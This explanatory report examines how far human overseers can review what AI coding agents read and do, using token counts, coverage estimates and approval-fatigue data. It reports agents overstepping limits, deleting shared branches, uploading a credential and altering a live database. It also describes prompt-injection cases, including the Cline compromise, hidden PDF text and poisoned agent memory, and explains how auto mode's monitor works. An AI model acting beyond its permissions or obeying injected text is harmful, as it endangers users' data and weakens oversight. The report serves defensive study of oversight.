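# Human oversight of AI agents that read more than people can review

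## What agents read and what an overseer would have to check

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It plans a step, calls a tool such as a file reader or web browser, reads the result, and plans again until it has finished the task. Organisations use agents to write software, process documents and answer customers' questions. Because agents act as well as write, companies and lawmakers want people to supervise them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. An overseer is a person, often the user who set the task, who is responsible for noticing and stopping what an agent should not do.

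An agent may read dozens of files and web pages to produce a paragraph of results, and any of that material can change what the agent does. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI systems make errors that a review of outputs alone does not catch, so checking the paragraph is not enough. But most overseers cannot check everything else, because agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can read them.

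### The agent loop in one coding session

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, carries out a user's instruction. The software around the model, called the harness in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), combines the instruction with standing instructions and a list of available tools to form a prompt. The model receives the prompt as tokens, the units of text it processes, each about three quarters of an English word. It can then request a tool call, which is a single action such as reading a file, fetching a page or running a command. The harness carries out the call, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. The loop stops when the model writes a message to the user without requesting another call. A single instruction can set off hundreds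 of tool calls.

*Explore the context window*, an interactive page in the manual for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, simulates a session with illustrative token counts. The user asks the agent to fix a bug that causes a login error after credentials refresh. The agent reads the main login file, follows its references into two more files, reads the existing tests and searches the code for a related name. It then explains the bug, edits the login file, adds a test, runs the test suite and reports back.

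| What enters the session | Tokens | What the person sees |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions, project notes and saved memory, all loaded in advance | 7,850 | Nothing |
| The user's instruction | 45 | All of it |
| Four code files | 6,900 | A brief notice for each |
| Two files of project rules, loaded automatically | 670 | One line for each |
| Search results | 600 | A notice that the search ran |
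| The agent's explanation of the bug | 800 | All of it |
| Two edits: the fix and a new test | 1,000 | All of both |
| Messages from an automatic code formatter | 220 | Nothing |
| Output of the test suite | 1,200 | A notice and the number of passes |
| The agent's closing summary | 400 | All of it |

After the 45-token instruction, the agent reads 9,590 tokens that the user sees only as one-line notices or not at all. The user sees another 2,200 tokens in full, all written by the agent. The session ends with a report that begins "Fixed token rotation. Added regression test. All tests pass." (the "token" here is a login credential). The user could open and read the four code files, but the report gives no reason to do so.

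The agent fetches no web pages in this session, but a fetched page would join the prompt as text, just as a file does, while the user would see a short notice. Later in the simulation, the user asks for research on a second problem, and the agent hands the work to a subagent, a separate agent with its own prompt. The subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns 420 tokens. The main agent writes its second fix from those 420 tokens, so at that point neither the user nor the main agent has read the files behind the fix.

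An overseer could inspect an agent's context or its transcript. The context is everything the model receives at one step. The transcript is the full record of a session: instructions, content read, tool calls, and the model's reasoning where it is available. The two differ in long sessions because the harness replaces earlier material with a summary when the session nears the model's token limit. The agent then no longer has the exact code it read, and an overseer needs a saved transcript to see it. Even a saved transcript may be incomplete. In the Codex records that Bolin shows, the model's reasoning appears as a short readable summary beside an encrypted block.

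### Harmful actions and corrupted conclusions

Material that only the agent has read can do damage in two ways, and they call for different kinds of checking.

An overseer would have to check, among other things, for harmful actions such as deletions, leaks or unwanted payments. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives three examples from an internal log: one agent deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's login credential to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to agents taking more initiative than the user wanted. An agent may also misjudge how far an action's effects reach or, in principle, pursue a goal of its own.

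Prompt injection is the remaining cause on Anthropic's list, and the one that comes directly from reading. Someone places text in a file, web page or tool output that an agent will read, in order to redirect the agent. This works because instructions and data reach the model in the same form, as text in one prompt. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found live websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

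A reviewer can often recognise a harmful action without knowing what led to it. Anthropic's auto mode relies on this. A second model, the monitor, judges risky actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but none of the files or pages the agent read. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address, and the agent obeys. Sending passwords to a stranger is wrong whatever prompted it, so the monitor can judge the action without seeing the file. Withholding the file also prevents it from misleading the monitor. Anthropic acknowledges a drawback. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels a particular job, the monitor's input doesn't show whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

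An attack on users of Cline, a coding agent with around 90,000 downloads a week, followed this pattern in February 2026. Two months earlier, the company had set up an agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, to sort the bug reports and requests that any user of the code-hosting site GitHub can post. The agent could also run commands. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, an unknown attacker reportedly used prompt injection against the agent and then obtained a credential for publishing Cline's software. On February 17, someone used the credential to release an unauthorised version, which installed a separate AI agent, OpenClaw, on users' machines.

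StepSecurity, an outside firm whose system watches for suspicious packages, was the first to notice, 14 minutes after the release. It did not need to see the text that had misled the agent, because the package contained an installation script that did not belong there. Cline took nearly eight hours to publish a corrected version. By then, users had downloaded the bad one about 4,000 times, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). The damage was small by luck. OpenClaw is legitimate software, and Cline found no evidence that user data had leaked.

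The second kind of damage is a corrupted conclusion: a wrong fact, a bad recommendation or a subtle bug caused by something the agent read. It looks like ordinary work. In March 2026, after a week of outages on its retail site, Amazon said that in one of the incidents an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. No attacker was involved, and there was no suspicious text for a filter to find. Someone who read only the advice would have had little reason to object. To find the mistake, they would have had to check the wiki page and know that it was out of date.

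The simulated bug fix could go wrong in the same way if a comment in one of the four code files gave an outdated rule for when credentials expire. The agent might follow the comment, fix the wrong thing, and write a test based on the same rule. The edit would then look reasonable and the tests would pass. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers supervising coding agents took passing tests as a sign that the code was correct.

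To review what an agent read, an overseer needs the text as the agent received it, which may differ from what a person sees in the same source. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave two AI assistants an algebra quiz as a PDF and asked for worked answers. One version contained an extra problem that software could extract but that did not appear on the page. Both assistants solved it correctly, although by Howard's account they recognised that something about the document was odd. An overseer who opened that PDF to check the work would not have seen the extra problem.

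The source may also lie outside the session. Agents can save notes for later use, like the 680 tokens of memory that load at the start of the simulated bug fix. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports a warning from the security company Forcepoint that an agent can save hidden text from a web page to its memory as fact and trust it weeks later in an unrelated task. A reviewer who checked every page the agent read in the later session would find nothing wrong.

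The two kinds of damage can overlap. A corrupted conclusion often does harm through an action that somebody takes later, as the engineer at Amazon did. Some actions are harmful only because of a mistake behind them. Cancelling a job, for example, is routine unless the job belongs to someone else. The distinction still matters for review, because a reviewer can check for most harmful actions with only the instruction and the action, but needs the sources as well to check for a corrupted conclusion.

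### What the purposes of oversight require a person to read

How much an overseer has to read also depends on the purpose of the oversight, which can be to prevent harm, detect it after it happens, or establish who was responsible for it.

Prevention gives an overseer the least time but also requires the least reading. Someone has to judge an action before it runs, and the instruction and the proposed action are usually enough for that. In the simulated bug fix, they total 1,045 tokens plus a few short commands. People asked to approve every step tend to develop approval fatigue and click "approve" without looking. Auto mode reduces the number of actions that need checking. It allows file reads and searches without a check, as well as edits inside the project folder, which people can review later through the project's version history. The monitor examines the rest, including most shell commands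 and web requests. This kind of check catches only harmful actions. To stop a corrupted conclusion before anyone relies on it, a reviewer would have to go through the sources first.

Detection can wait until the session is over, and a reviewer can skip most sessions, but each session reviewed takes more reading. To look for a corrupted conclusion in the bug fix, a reviewer would need to read the instruction, the 9,590 tokens the agent took in and the 2,200 it wrote. The total is 11,835 tokens, about eleven times the reading needed for prevention. Delay can also allow harm, as it did with Cline's 4,000 downloads. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people have to assess agents while they run, because some of their mistakes are hard or impossible to undo. That is a good argument against relying on detection for deletions, payments and leaks, but a weaker one for a wrong figure in a draft report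 that nobody will use until next week.

Assigning responsibility requires reading only the few sessions in which something went wrong, but it can require reading the full record of each. For the bug fix that means 19,685 tokens, since the fault might lie in the standing instructions or the saved memory. Even the full record may not be enough. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) traces the attack to a series of human decisions. The company let any GitHub user's text reach an agent that could run commands, left a security researcher's January 1 warning unaddressed until the researcher went public on February 9, and then deleted the wrong credential, leaving the exposed one working. A record of what the agent read would contain almost none of this, so an investigator also needs the agent's settings, the names of the people who approved them, and the warnings those people received.

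Without such records, the question can stay open. Amazon maintains that the cause of its incident was unrelated to AI, and that its systems let a user's error spread further than it should have. In *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, Roytburg (2026) relays a Financial Times report that an internal document first named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that the reference was gone by the time of the meeting the document was written for. To settle the question, an outsider would need the wiki page as it stood that day, the tool's answer, and an account of what the engineer did with that answer.

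Four methods help people oversee an agent when they can review only part of what it reads and does. Provenance records show where each piece of content came from and what has happened to it since, so a reviewer who doubts a conclusion can trace it back to its source. Taint analysis marks data from untrusted sources and follows the mark through the agent's work, so the system can keep such data from influencing a dangerous action. Automated triage uses models or programs to sort content and actions by how much they need a person's attention. In a sampling audit, people closely examine a random selection of sessions or actions and use it to estimate how many problems the rest contain.

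## Measuring the gap between agent reading and human review

How much an organisation needs these methods depends on how much its agents read and how many hours its people have to check it. The two come together in coverage, which is the share of new content, or of actions, that a person actually reviews. An organisation can estimate coverage in four steps, mostly from usage records it already has:

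1. Count the input tokens that the agents processed over a typical day or week.
2. Remove re-sent context, the earlier material that the harness sends to the model again at every step. What remains is new content, which the agent had not already received in the same session.
3. Convert the new content into the hours a person would need to read it.
4. Divide those reading hours by the hours available for review. The answer is the number of times over that the reading exceeds the reviewers' time. The same division upside down gives the coverage.

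Even a small task produces a lot of reading. In the simulated bug fix, there were 9,590 tokens that the user did not see in full. That is about 7,200 words, or half an hour's reading at an ordinary pace.

### Separating new content from re-sent context

Usage records differ in what they count as "input tokens". Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, counted every token the model read at every turn, including earlier conversation that the harness sent again. Sepidband, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *FlowPlan*, counted only tokens that the provider had not stored from an earlier request. Both studies used Claude Code. On one set of bug fixes, Sepidband and colleagues recorded about 300 such tokens per task, while the agent processed 3.7 million tokens in all. Anyone using such a record needs to know which categories its total includes.

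A simple model shows why the totals get so large. Suppose an agent takes n steps, each step adds k tokens to the prompt, and the harness sends the whole prompt every time. The model receives k tokens at the first step, 2k at the second and nk at the last. The gross input, meaning everything the model receives, is

k + 2k + … + nk = kn(n + 1)/2

The new content is only kn, because each of the n steps added k tokens once. Dividing new content by gross input gives the new share:

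kn ÷ [kn(n + 1)/2] = 2/(n + 1)

New content makes up 20% of gross input in a session of 9 steps, 5% in one of 39 steps and 1% in one of 199 steps. Doubling the steps doubles the new content but roughly quadruples the gross input. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls the growth in gross input exponential, but it is quadratic if each step adds a similar amount.

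The k tokens include the agent's own messages and tool calls, which are added to the prompt along with the results. An overseer would want to read those too, so there is no need to subtract them.

Real agents add more tokens at some steps than at others. A token that arrives at step i counts n − i + 1 times in the gross input. In a 39-step session, a file opened at the first step counts 39 times, and test output from the last step counts once. Coding agents usually explore the code before they edit it, so much of their reading comes early and the true share of new tokens falls below 2/(n + 1). Standing instructions and tool descriptions lower it further because they are in the prompt from the start.

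Prompt caching makes the share of input that is new easier to measure. When a request begins with exactly the same tokens as a recent one, the provider's server can reuse its earlier work on them. According to Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions*, reading a token from the cache costs a tenth of the normal input price. Writing one costs up to twice the normal price, but normally happens only once per token. As Sepidband and colleagues point out, caching lowers the bill without reducing the number of tokens the model processes, so the formula for gross input still holds. An overseer can estimate the new share from the bill because it lists the categories separately. Cache reads are re-sent context, while cache writes, plus any input that bypassed the cache, are roughly the new content. Where a provider reports only total and cached input, subtracting cached input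 from the total gives a similar estimate.

Sepidband and colleagues report these categories for Claude Code with two models on three sets of programming tasks. SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Verified contain real problems in Python projects, and SecBench contains security flaws in C and C++ code. The table adds up the input categories from their unmodified runs and converts the new content into reading time at 238 words a minute.

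| Tasks and model | Gross input per task | New content per task | New share | Time to read the new content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3,698,000 | 63,900 | 1.7% | 3.4 hours |
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3,402,000 | 51,200 | 1.5% | 2.7 hours |
| SecBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 763,000 | 29,000 | 3.8% | 1.5 hours |
| SWE-bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1,146,000 | 27,800 | 2.4% | 1.5 hours |
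| SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 5 | 800,000 | 18,500 | 2.3% | 1.0 hour |
| SecBench, Claude Sonnet 5 | 677,000 | 23,500 | 3.5% | 1.2 hours |

The measured shares are lower than the formula 2/(n + 1) predicts. With Haiku 4.5, a SecBench session lasted about 15 model calls, for which the formula gives 12.5%, more than three times the measured 3.8%. Much of the difference comes from text that was cached before the session began. Prompts averaged about 51,000 tokens, but a whole session wrote only 29,000 tokens to the cache, so at least 22,000 tokens of a typical prompt must have been there already. These were probably standing instructions and tool descriptions, which stay the same between sessions. The formula is therefore likely to overstate the reading, and is a fallback for when only the gross total and the number of steps are available.

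Cache writes can also overstate how much new material an agent read. A cache lasts for a limited time, and Bai and colleagues paid for five minutes. If an agent waits longer than that for its user, the provider may have to store the same material again, and the record will show a second write. Changing the beginning of the prompt has the same effect.

Summarising earlier material, known as context compaction, breaks the formula more seriously. Suppose a 39-step session adds 100,000 tokens of new content in equal steps. Without compaction, the gross input is 2 million tokens. If the harness compacts the history after every 13 steps, and the summaries are short enough to ignore, the gross input is

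3 × (k × 13 × 14/2) = 700,000 tokens

The agent has still read 100,000 tokens of new content, so new content makes up 14% of the total. An overseer who applied the 5% share to the lower total would estimate 35,000 tokens and miss nearly two thirds of what the agent read. If compaction happens every m steps, the share of new content is close to 2/(m + 1), regardless of session length.

Compaction also distorts cache records, because the provider has to store the rewritten history. Sepidband and colleagues tested AgentDiet, which uses a second model to compress the agent's history while the agent works. On SWE-bench Pro with Haiku 4.5, it cut cache reads from 3.6 to 2.6 million tokens per task but nearly tripled cache writes, from 63,600 to 180,300. The tasks were the same, so most of that increase was probably old material rewritten. An agent may also reread a file that the compressed history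 no longer contains.

Counting from the session log, where one exists, is more reliable. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code saves each message, tool use and result to a plain-text file on the user's computer. A script can add up the tokens in those entries without correcting for re-sent context, because the log contains each result once rather than every full prompt sent to the model. The script should also include the logs of any subagents.

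### Converting tokens into hours and coverage

Suppose a small team runs 20 agent tasks a day. Each task takes 39 steps and 2 million gross input tokens, and the team has one hour a day to read what the agents read.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gross input per day | 20 × 2 million | 40 million tokens |
| New share | 2/(39 + 1) | 5% |
| New content per day | 5% of 40 million | 2 million tokens |
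| The same in words | 2 million × 3/4 | 1.5 million words |
| Reading time | 1.5 million ÷ 238 words a minute | 105 hours |
| Coverage from one hour of review | 1 ÷ 105 | About 1% |

Reading everything would take 13 people a full eight-hour day without a break. If the team had not corrected for re-sent context, it would have calculated 2,100 hours of reading and 0.05% coverage.

Two million gross tokens per task is within the range that Sepidband and colleagues measured, but 100,000 tokens of new content is more than they measured. Anthropic's *Best practices* also puts a single debugging session in the tens of thousands of tokens. At the highest figure in the earlier table, 63,900 tokens per task, the team's 20 tasks would take 67 hours to read, and one hour would cover 1.5% of the content. Even at the lowest, 18,500 tokens, they would take 19 hours, and one hour would cover only about 5%.

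The 238 words a minute is also an assumption. It is a reasonable pace for an adult reading English prose silently, but much of what a coding agent reads is code, and a reviewer often has to stop and look up what a line refers to. The conversion of three quarters of a word per token also comes from English prose. For code, a team should instead measure minutes per thousand tokens, by giving reviewers code from a few past sessions and timing how long they need before they can explain what the code does. At 238 words a minute, 10,000 tokens take 32 minutes. If reviewers need 95 minutes for 10,000 tokens of code, the 105 hours in the example become 315, and one hour of review covers 0.3% of the material.

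Reading time is only the minimum time that checking takes, because a person can read a page in a few minutes without discovering that it is out of date. A team that also wants reviewers to verify facts should time that work separately.

Coverage of actions is usually much higher than coverage of content. If each of the 39 steps contains one tool call, the 20 tasks produce 780 actions a day. Suppose a reviewer needs 15 seconds to compare an action with the user's instruction. Reviewing all 780 would take three and a quarter hours, and one hour would cover 31%. The same reviewer's coverage that day is 1% or 31%, depending on whether the team counts content or actions, so a coverage figure means little without its unit. As the earlier examples showed, judging actions can stop a leak or a deletion but would miss most corrupted conclusions.

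The hours available for review should include only the time people actually spend on it. A manager may be responsible for all 20 tasks and have no time set aside to check any of them. Some review is also unplanned. In a survey at the software company JetBrains, 55% of the 299 employees who answered the question said they had handled colleagues' material that they suspected was AI-generated, spending an average of 1.6 hours a week on it. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) reports that team leads were more likely than others to have handled such material (73% against 50%). These are the employees' own estimates, and they concern time spent on what agents produced, which leaves little time to review what agents read.

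### What companies and researchers have measured

Agarwal and colleagues also analysed 3.1 million calls to coding agents by 406 JetBrains engineers between 29 June and 8 August 2026. An internal gateway recorded the time and size of every call, but not its contents. The median call sent the model about 400 times as many tokens as it received back, and most of the input was re-sent context.

That figure compares the model's gross input with its output, so it doesn't measure the gap between agent reading and human reading. In the runs by Sepidband and colleagues, gross input was about 140 to 280 times output, but new content was only four to seven times output. If the share of input that was new at JetBrains was also between 1.5% and 3.8%, its 400 input tokens per output token included 6 to 15 new ones. An overseer who read all of an agent's output and nothing else would still have missed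 most of the text the agent had read.

Agent use varied widely among the JetBrains engineers. Over five weeks, an engineer at the 90th percentile used 71 times as many tokens as one at the 10th, and the heaviest third of users accounted for 79% of the total. A company-wide average would describe few of them well. An engineer who runs one short task a day may be able to read all of it, while a heavy user on the same team can read almost none of theirs. It makes more sense to measure coverage for each overseer, or at least separately for heavy and light users.

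The measurement also goes out of date. A new model arrived during the study and accounted for 45% of all token use within two weeks. Engineers used about 45% more tokens for the same number of commits (saved code changes) in weeks when they worked with it. When an engineer's weekly token use was higher than their commits would predict, a larger share of calls came from sessions longer than two hours, where re-sent context builds up. A rise in gross tokens can therefore come from longer sessions as well as from more reading, and distinguishing the two requires a new count.

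The number of sessions a team has to measure depends on how much runs of the same task vary. Bai and colleagues had eight models attempt 500 coding problems four times each, using the same agent software, OpenHands. They report in the abstract that runs on the same task can differ by up to 30 times in total tokens, but in the body of the paper they put the most expensive run at about twice the cheapest. These figures can both be true because the larger one is the widest gap they found on any task, and their wording does not limit it to runs by one model. The smaller one compares a single model's four runs on the same problem, averaged over all 500 problems.

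Trivedi and Schmitt ran each task ten times on each version of the code. The run that used the most input tokens typically used about 2.5 times as many as the run that used the fewest. This fits the twofold average, since more runs give more chances of an extreme one. In their widest case, ten runs on the same code ranged from 1.4 million to 10.6 million tokens. The typical twofold difference is the more useful one for planning, because a team that measured only one session could easily be wrong by that much. A few dozen sessions would give a steadier average. The rare extremes matter more to someone who has promised to read a particular session in full.

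Neither people nor agents are good at predicting how much an agent will read. Bai and colleagues compared token use with professional developers' estimates of how long each problem would take a person. The two were only weakly related, and 6.7% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. They also had the models estimate their own token use before starting. The best correlation with actual use was 0.39, where 1 would be perfect, and all eight models' estimates were too low, especially for input tokens. A reviewer who planned time around an agent's forecast would usually set aside too little.

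Companies often report how long agents run instead of how much they read. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in the company's research organisation in mid-August, counting eight hours as a workday. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. At the August ratio, if researchers spent their whole workday watching agents, one at a time, they would see about a third of the agents' running time.

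The heaviest users are much further from keeping up. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that employees at the 99th percentile of daily use regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) puts the figure at about 71 hours, against 2.5 hours for the median employee on 11 June. The 71 hours is the total running time of agents that worked in parallel. A person who watched for an eight-hour day would see about 11% of it.

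Over a week in June, 28.6% of users on OpenAI's staff ran five or more agents at once at some point, and only 10.7% never ran two at once. Among outside users with business accounts, 67.4% never ran two at once. Johnston and colleagues warn that OpenAI does not represent a typical organisation.

Running time is also a poor measure of how much new content an agent reads. Johnston and colleagues counted gaps of up to 30 minutes between an agent's responses as running time, so an agent that waits 20 minutes for a test to finish adds 20 minutes to the total but perhaps only a few hundred tokens of reading. Another agent could open 15 long files in the same time. The figures do show that nobody can supervise the heaviest users' agents just by watching them work.

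Spending is even harder to interpret, because the same bill could cover very different amounts of reading. OpenAI reports that in mid-August its median researcher used more than $600 of agent work a day at public prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Converting those amounts to tokens requires knowing which models the researchers used and how much of the input came from the cache. At the GPT-5 prices that Bai and colleagues list, a dollar bought 8 million tokens of cached input or 100,000 tokens of output.

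Reviewers don't gain hours when agents do more work. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed a company whose management had ordered it to double its output using AI tools. They concluded that human attention and judgment had become the bottleneck. According to Agarwal and colleagues' account, the company roughly doubled the number of code changes it accepted, while its spending on tokens rose at least twenty-fold. If the amount agents read grew even five-fold, a quarter of that increase, reviewers who had kept up before would have needed five times as many hours.

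The gap may be wider for skilled users than for beginners. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people typically made most decisions about what to do, while Claude made most decisions about how to do it. It also found that the more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did for each instruction. Experts may be better at spotting mistakes, but each of their requests also leads to more work that they don't see.

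The token counts above come from coding agents. An agent that researches questions on the web needs its own count, and its log should contain the necessary data, which are the number of pages it fetched and the tokens each one returned. For example, if such an agent fetched 30 pages of 3,000 tokens each, a person would need 4.7 hours to read them. The count should use the text that the tool passed to the agent, because some tools return a whole page and others an extract, and the agent may open only two of the ten links that a search lists.

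### What a coverage figure hides

A coverage figure counts every token of new content equally. Much of that content may be duplicated, come from a trusted source, or never affect the result, and an overseer who knows this can read much less of it.

Agent logs repeat text both within sessions and between them. Bai and colleagues found that around half of all file views and edits by the models that used more tokens were repeats on the same file. When an agent reopens a file, the text enters the log again, but a reviewer who has already read it learns nothing new. Trivedi and Schmitt counted only cases where the agent had edited the file in between, and in those cases the reviewer needs to see only the changed lines. Between sessions, the obvious repeat is the standing material loaded in advance. The simulated bug fix loaded 7,850 tokens of it, which would come to 157,000 tokens over 20 similar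 tasks. A reviewer could read it once and then look only at changes.

A script can find exact duplicates by computing a hash, a short string that is the same whenever the text is the same. Removing duplicates works well when a reviewer is looking for hidden instructions, but it is less safe when they are looking for corrupted conclusions, because a passage can be harmless in one task and misleading in another. For example, an outdated comment about when credentials expire does no damage until an agent has to fix the login code.

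Trusted content is material that someone responsible has already checked, such as code that colleagues reviewed before adding it to the project. Excluding it can greatly reduce how much a reviewer has to read for a coding agent, but hardly at all for an agent that browses the web. Trusting a source also rules out only some risks. A reviewer at Amazon who skipped trusted sources would have missed the outdated wiki page, because it was internal.

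Some of what an agent reads has little effect on what it does. Trivedi and Schmitt removed hundreds of markers from two projects. Most were notes that make a code checker ignore a line or remind a programmer of unfinished work. The gap in token use between the tidier and messier versions of each project barely changed, and they concluded that the markers had a negligible effect on the agents' paths. They also note that a single comment with an instruction for programmers to keep one file in sync with another can change which files an agent opens. Both kinds of text are short and look routine, so a reviewer can't easily tell in advance which will matter.

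A count of what agents read also needs to include sessions without a commit if the overseer is looking for leaks, since an agent can read a malicious page and send out a password without changing any code. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that up to about two fifths of token use at JetBrains did not vary with the number of commits an engineer made that week. Part of it went to research, planning and abandoned attempts. A reviewer looking for bugs in released code could reasonably leave out sessions without a commit.

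In the worked example, suppose 30% of the 2 million new tokens are duplicates and half of the rest is code the team has already reviewed. That leaves 700,000 tokens, or about 37 hours of reading, so one hour of review covers 2.7% of them. The team should report this figure beside the original 1% and state what it left out. Otherwise it could raise its reported coverage by calling more of its sources trusted.

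Coverage also weights all passages equally, regardless of importance. A prompt injection may be one sentence in 2 million tokens. An overseer who reads a random 1% of the content has about a 1% chance of seeing that sentence, and may not recognise it as an injection. Effective coverage is coverage multiplied by the share of problems that reviewers notice in what they read. If they notice half, the team's 1% coverage becomes 0.5% effective coverage.

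## How well people review when there is too much to review

Coverage alone overstates oversight because reviewers can miss problems in the items they review. Effective coverage is coverage multiplied by the detection rate, the share of problems in reviewed items that reviewers notice. If problems are equally common in reviewed and unreviewed items, effective coverage is the chance that a reviewer catches any given problem.

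When review time is fixed, raising coverage tends to lower the detection rate. If a team's agents perform 780 actions a day and its reviewer has one hour, the reviewer can check 240 actions at 15 seconds each, or all 780 at less than five seconds each. The table assumes that the reviewer notices half of the harmful actions at the slower pace. For the faster pace, it uses two rates that Anthropic measured among people approving an agent's commands.

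| How the reviewer spends the hour | Coverage | Detection rate | Effective coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 actions at 15 seconds each | 31% | 50% | 15% |
| All 780 actions | 100% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| All 780 actions, at the rate for long sessions | 100% | 5% | 5% |

The first arrangement catches the most, although the team would report 31% coverage for it and 100% for the others.

### One dangerous command per tester

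The two borrowed rates come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

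Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's monitor, the model that judges actions before they run, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its block rate did not change with session length.

The monitor blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only six (5%) of the 116 that the monitor allowed, so they rarely caught what the monitor missed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the monitor alone.

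The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose. A developer might look harder at a command that could delete a real database. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. The decline over a session is also hard to interpret, because part of it could reflect differences between testers. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random, and testers who clicked quickly would have reached 50 prompts soonest.

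Anthropic does not report how often testers refused harmless commands. Without that figure, a detection rate can mislead, because someone who refused prompts at random would also stop a few dangerous commands. In ordinary use, people refuse 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at a similar rate, their 5% detection rate late in a session was barely better than chance.

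The company was also evaluating its own product and published the result to justify a new default setting. The software developer Willison (2026) agreed that constant requests for approval do not make people safe, but pointed out that the monitor still missed 11% of the commands. Willison also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection in the same article.

Anthropic's evidence from real work supports the same conclusion but is weaker. The company had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode was optional at the time, so the two groups of users may have differed in other ways.

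People can review much better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people from outside the software industry approved or denied every action of a simulated personal assistant. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or announcing publicly that the user was travelling. Participants blocked these actions 59.6% of the time and approved the actions that the task required 94.1% of the time, so they were clearly distinguishing between the two.

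Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, written in plain language, and more than a third of them should have been refused. Anthropic's testers saw computer commands, sometimes dozens of them, and only one swapped prompt. The offences also differed in seriousness. For example, most of Yan's participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. The comparison can't show which difference mattered most, but it shows that 13.6% is not a fixed limit on human attention.

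### Approval fatigue

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%.

Many users avoid the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allow every command and another 43% allow programs such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can do almost anything. It also found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. An organisation that counts those sessions as supervised because the software has a permission system would overstate its coverage as well as its detection rate.

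A 97% approval rate does not by itself prove that people have stopped paying attention, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if 99 in 100 were harmless. But Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, warns against treating a high approval rate as evidence that an agent deserves more freedom. Reviewers with a long queue may approve familiar actions quickly, and the rate then depends on the reviewers as much as on the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, similarly concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

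The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. This suggests that they read the plans, though it isn't a detection rate either, since people often reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach. Claude presents a plan once, in prose, and the user has an opinion about what it covers. Permission prompts are usually harder to judge. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line.

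Even an attentive user can't always tell from a permission prompt what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). In one case, the agent asked for permission to run "python3 setup.py". This command is routinely used to install software, but it runs whatever code the file contains.

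Asking less often may not be enough to restore reviewers' attention. In another part of Yan's experiment, 35 people first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then faced about 11 prompts instead of 18. They approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions that reached them, compared with 40% among people who judged every action. The rules may not have caused this difference, because Yan did not assign everyone to the groups at random and the rules determined which actions people saw.

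### Shortcuts that developers use

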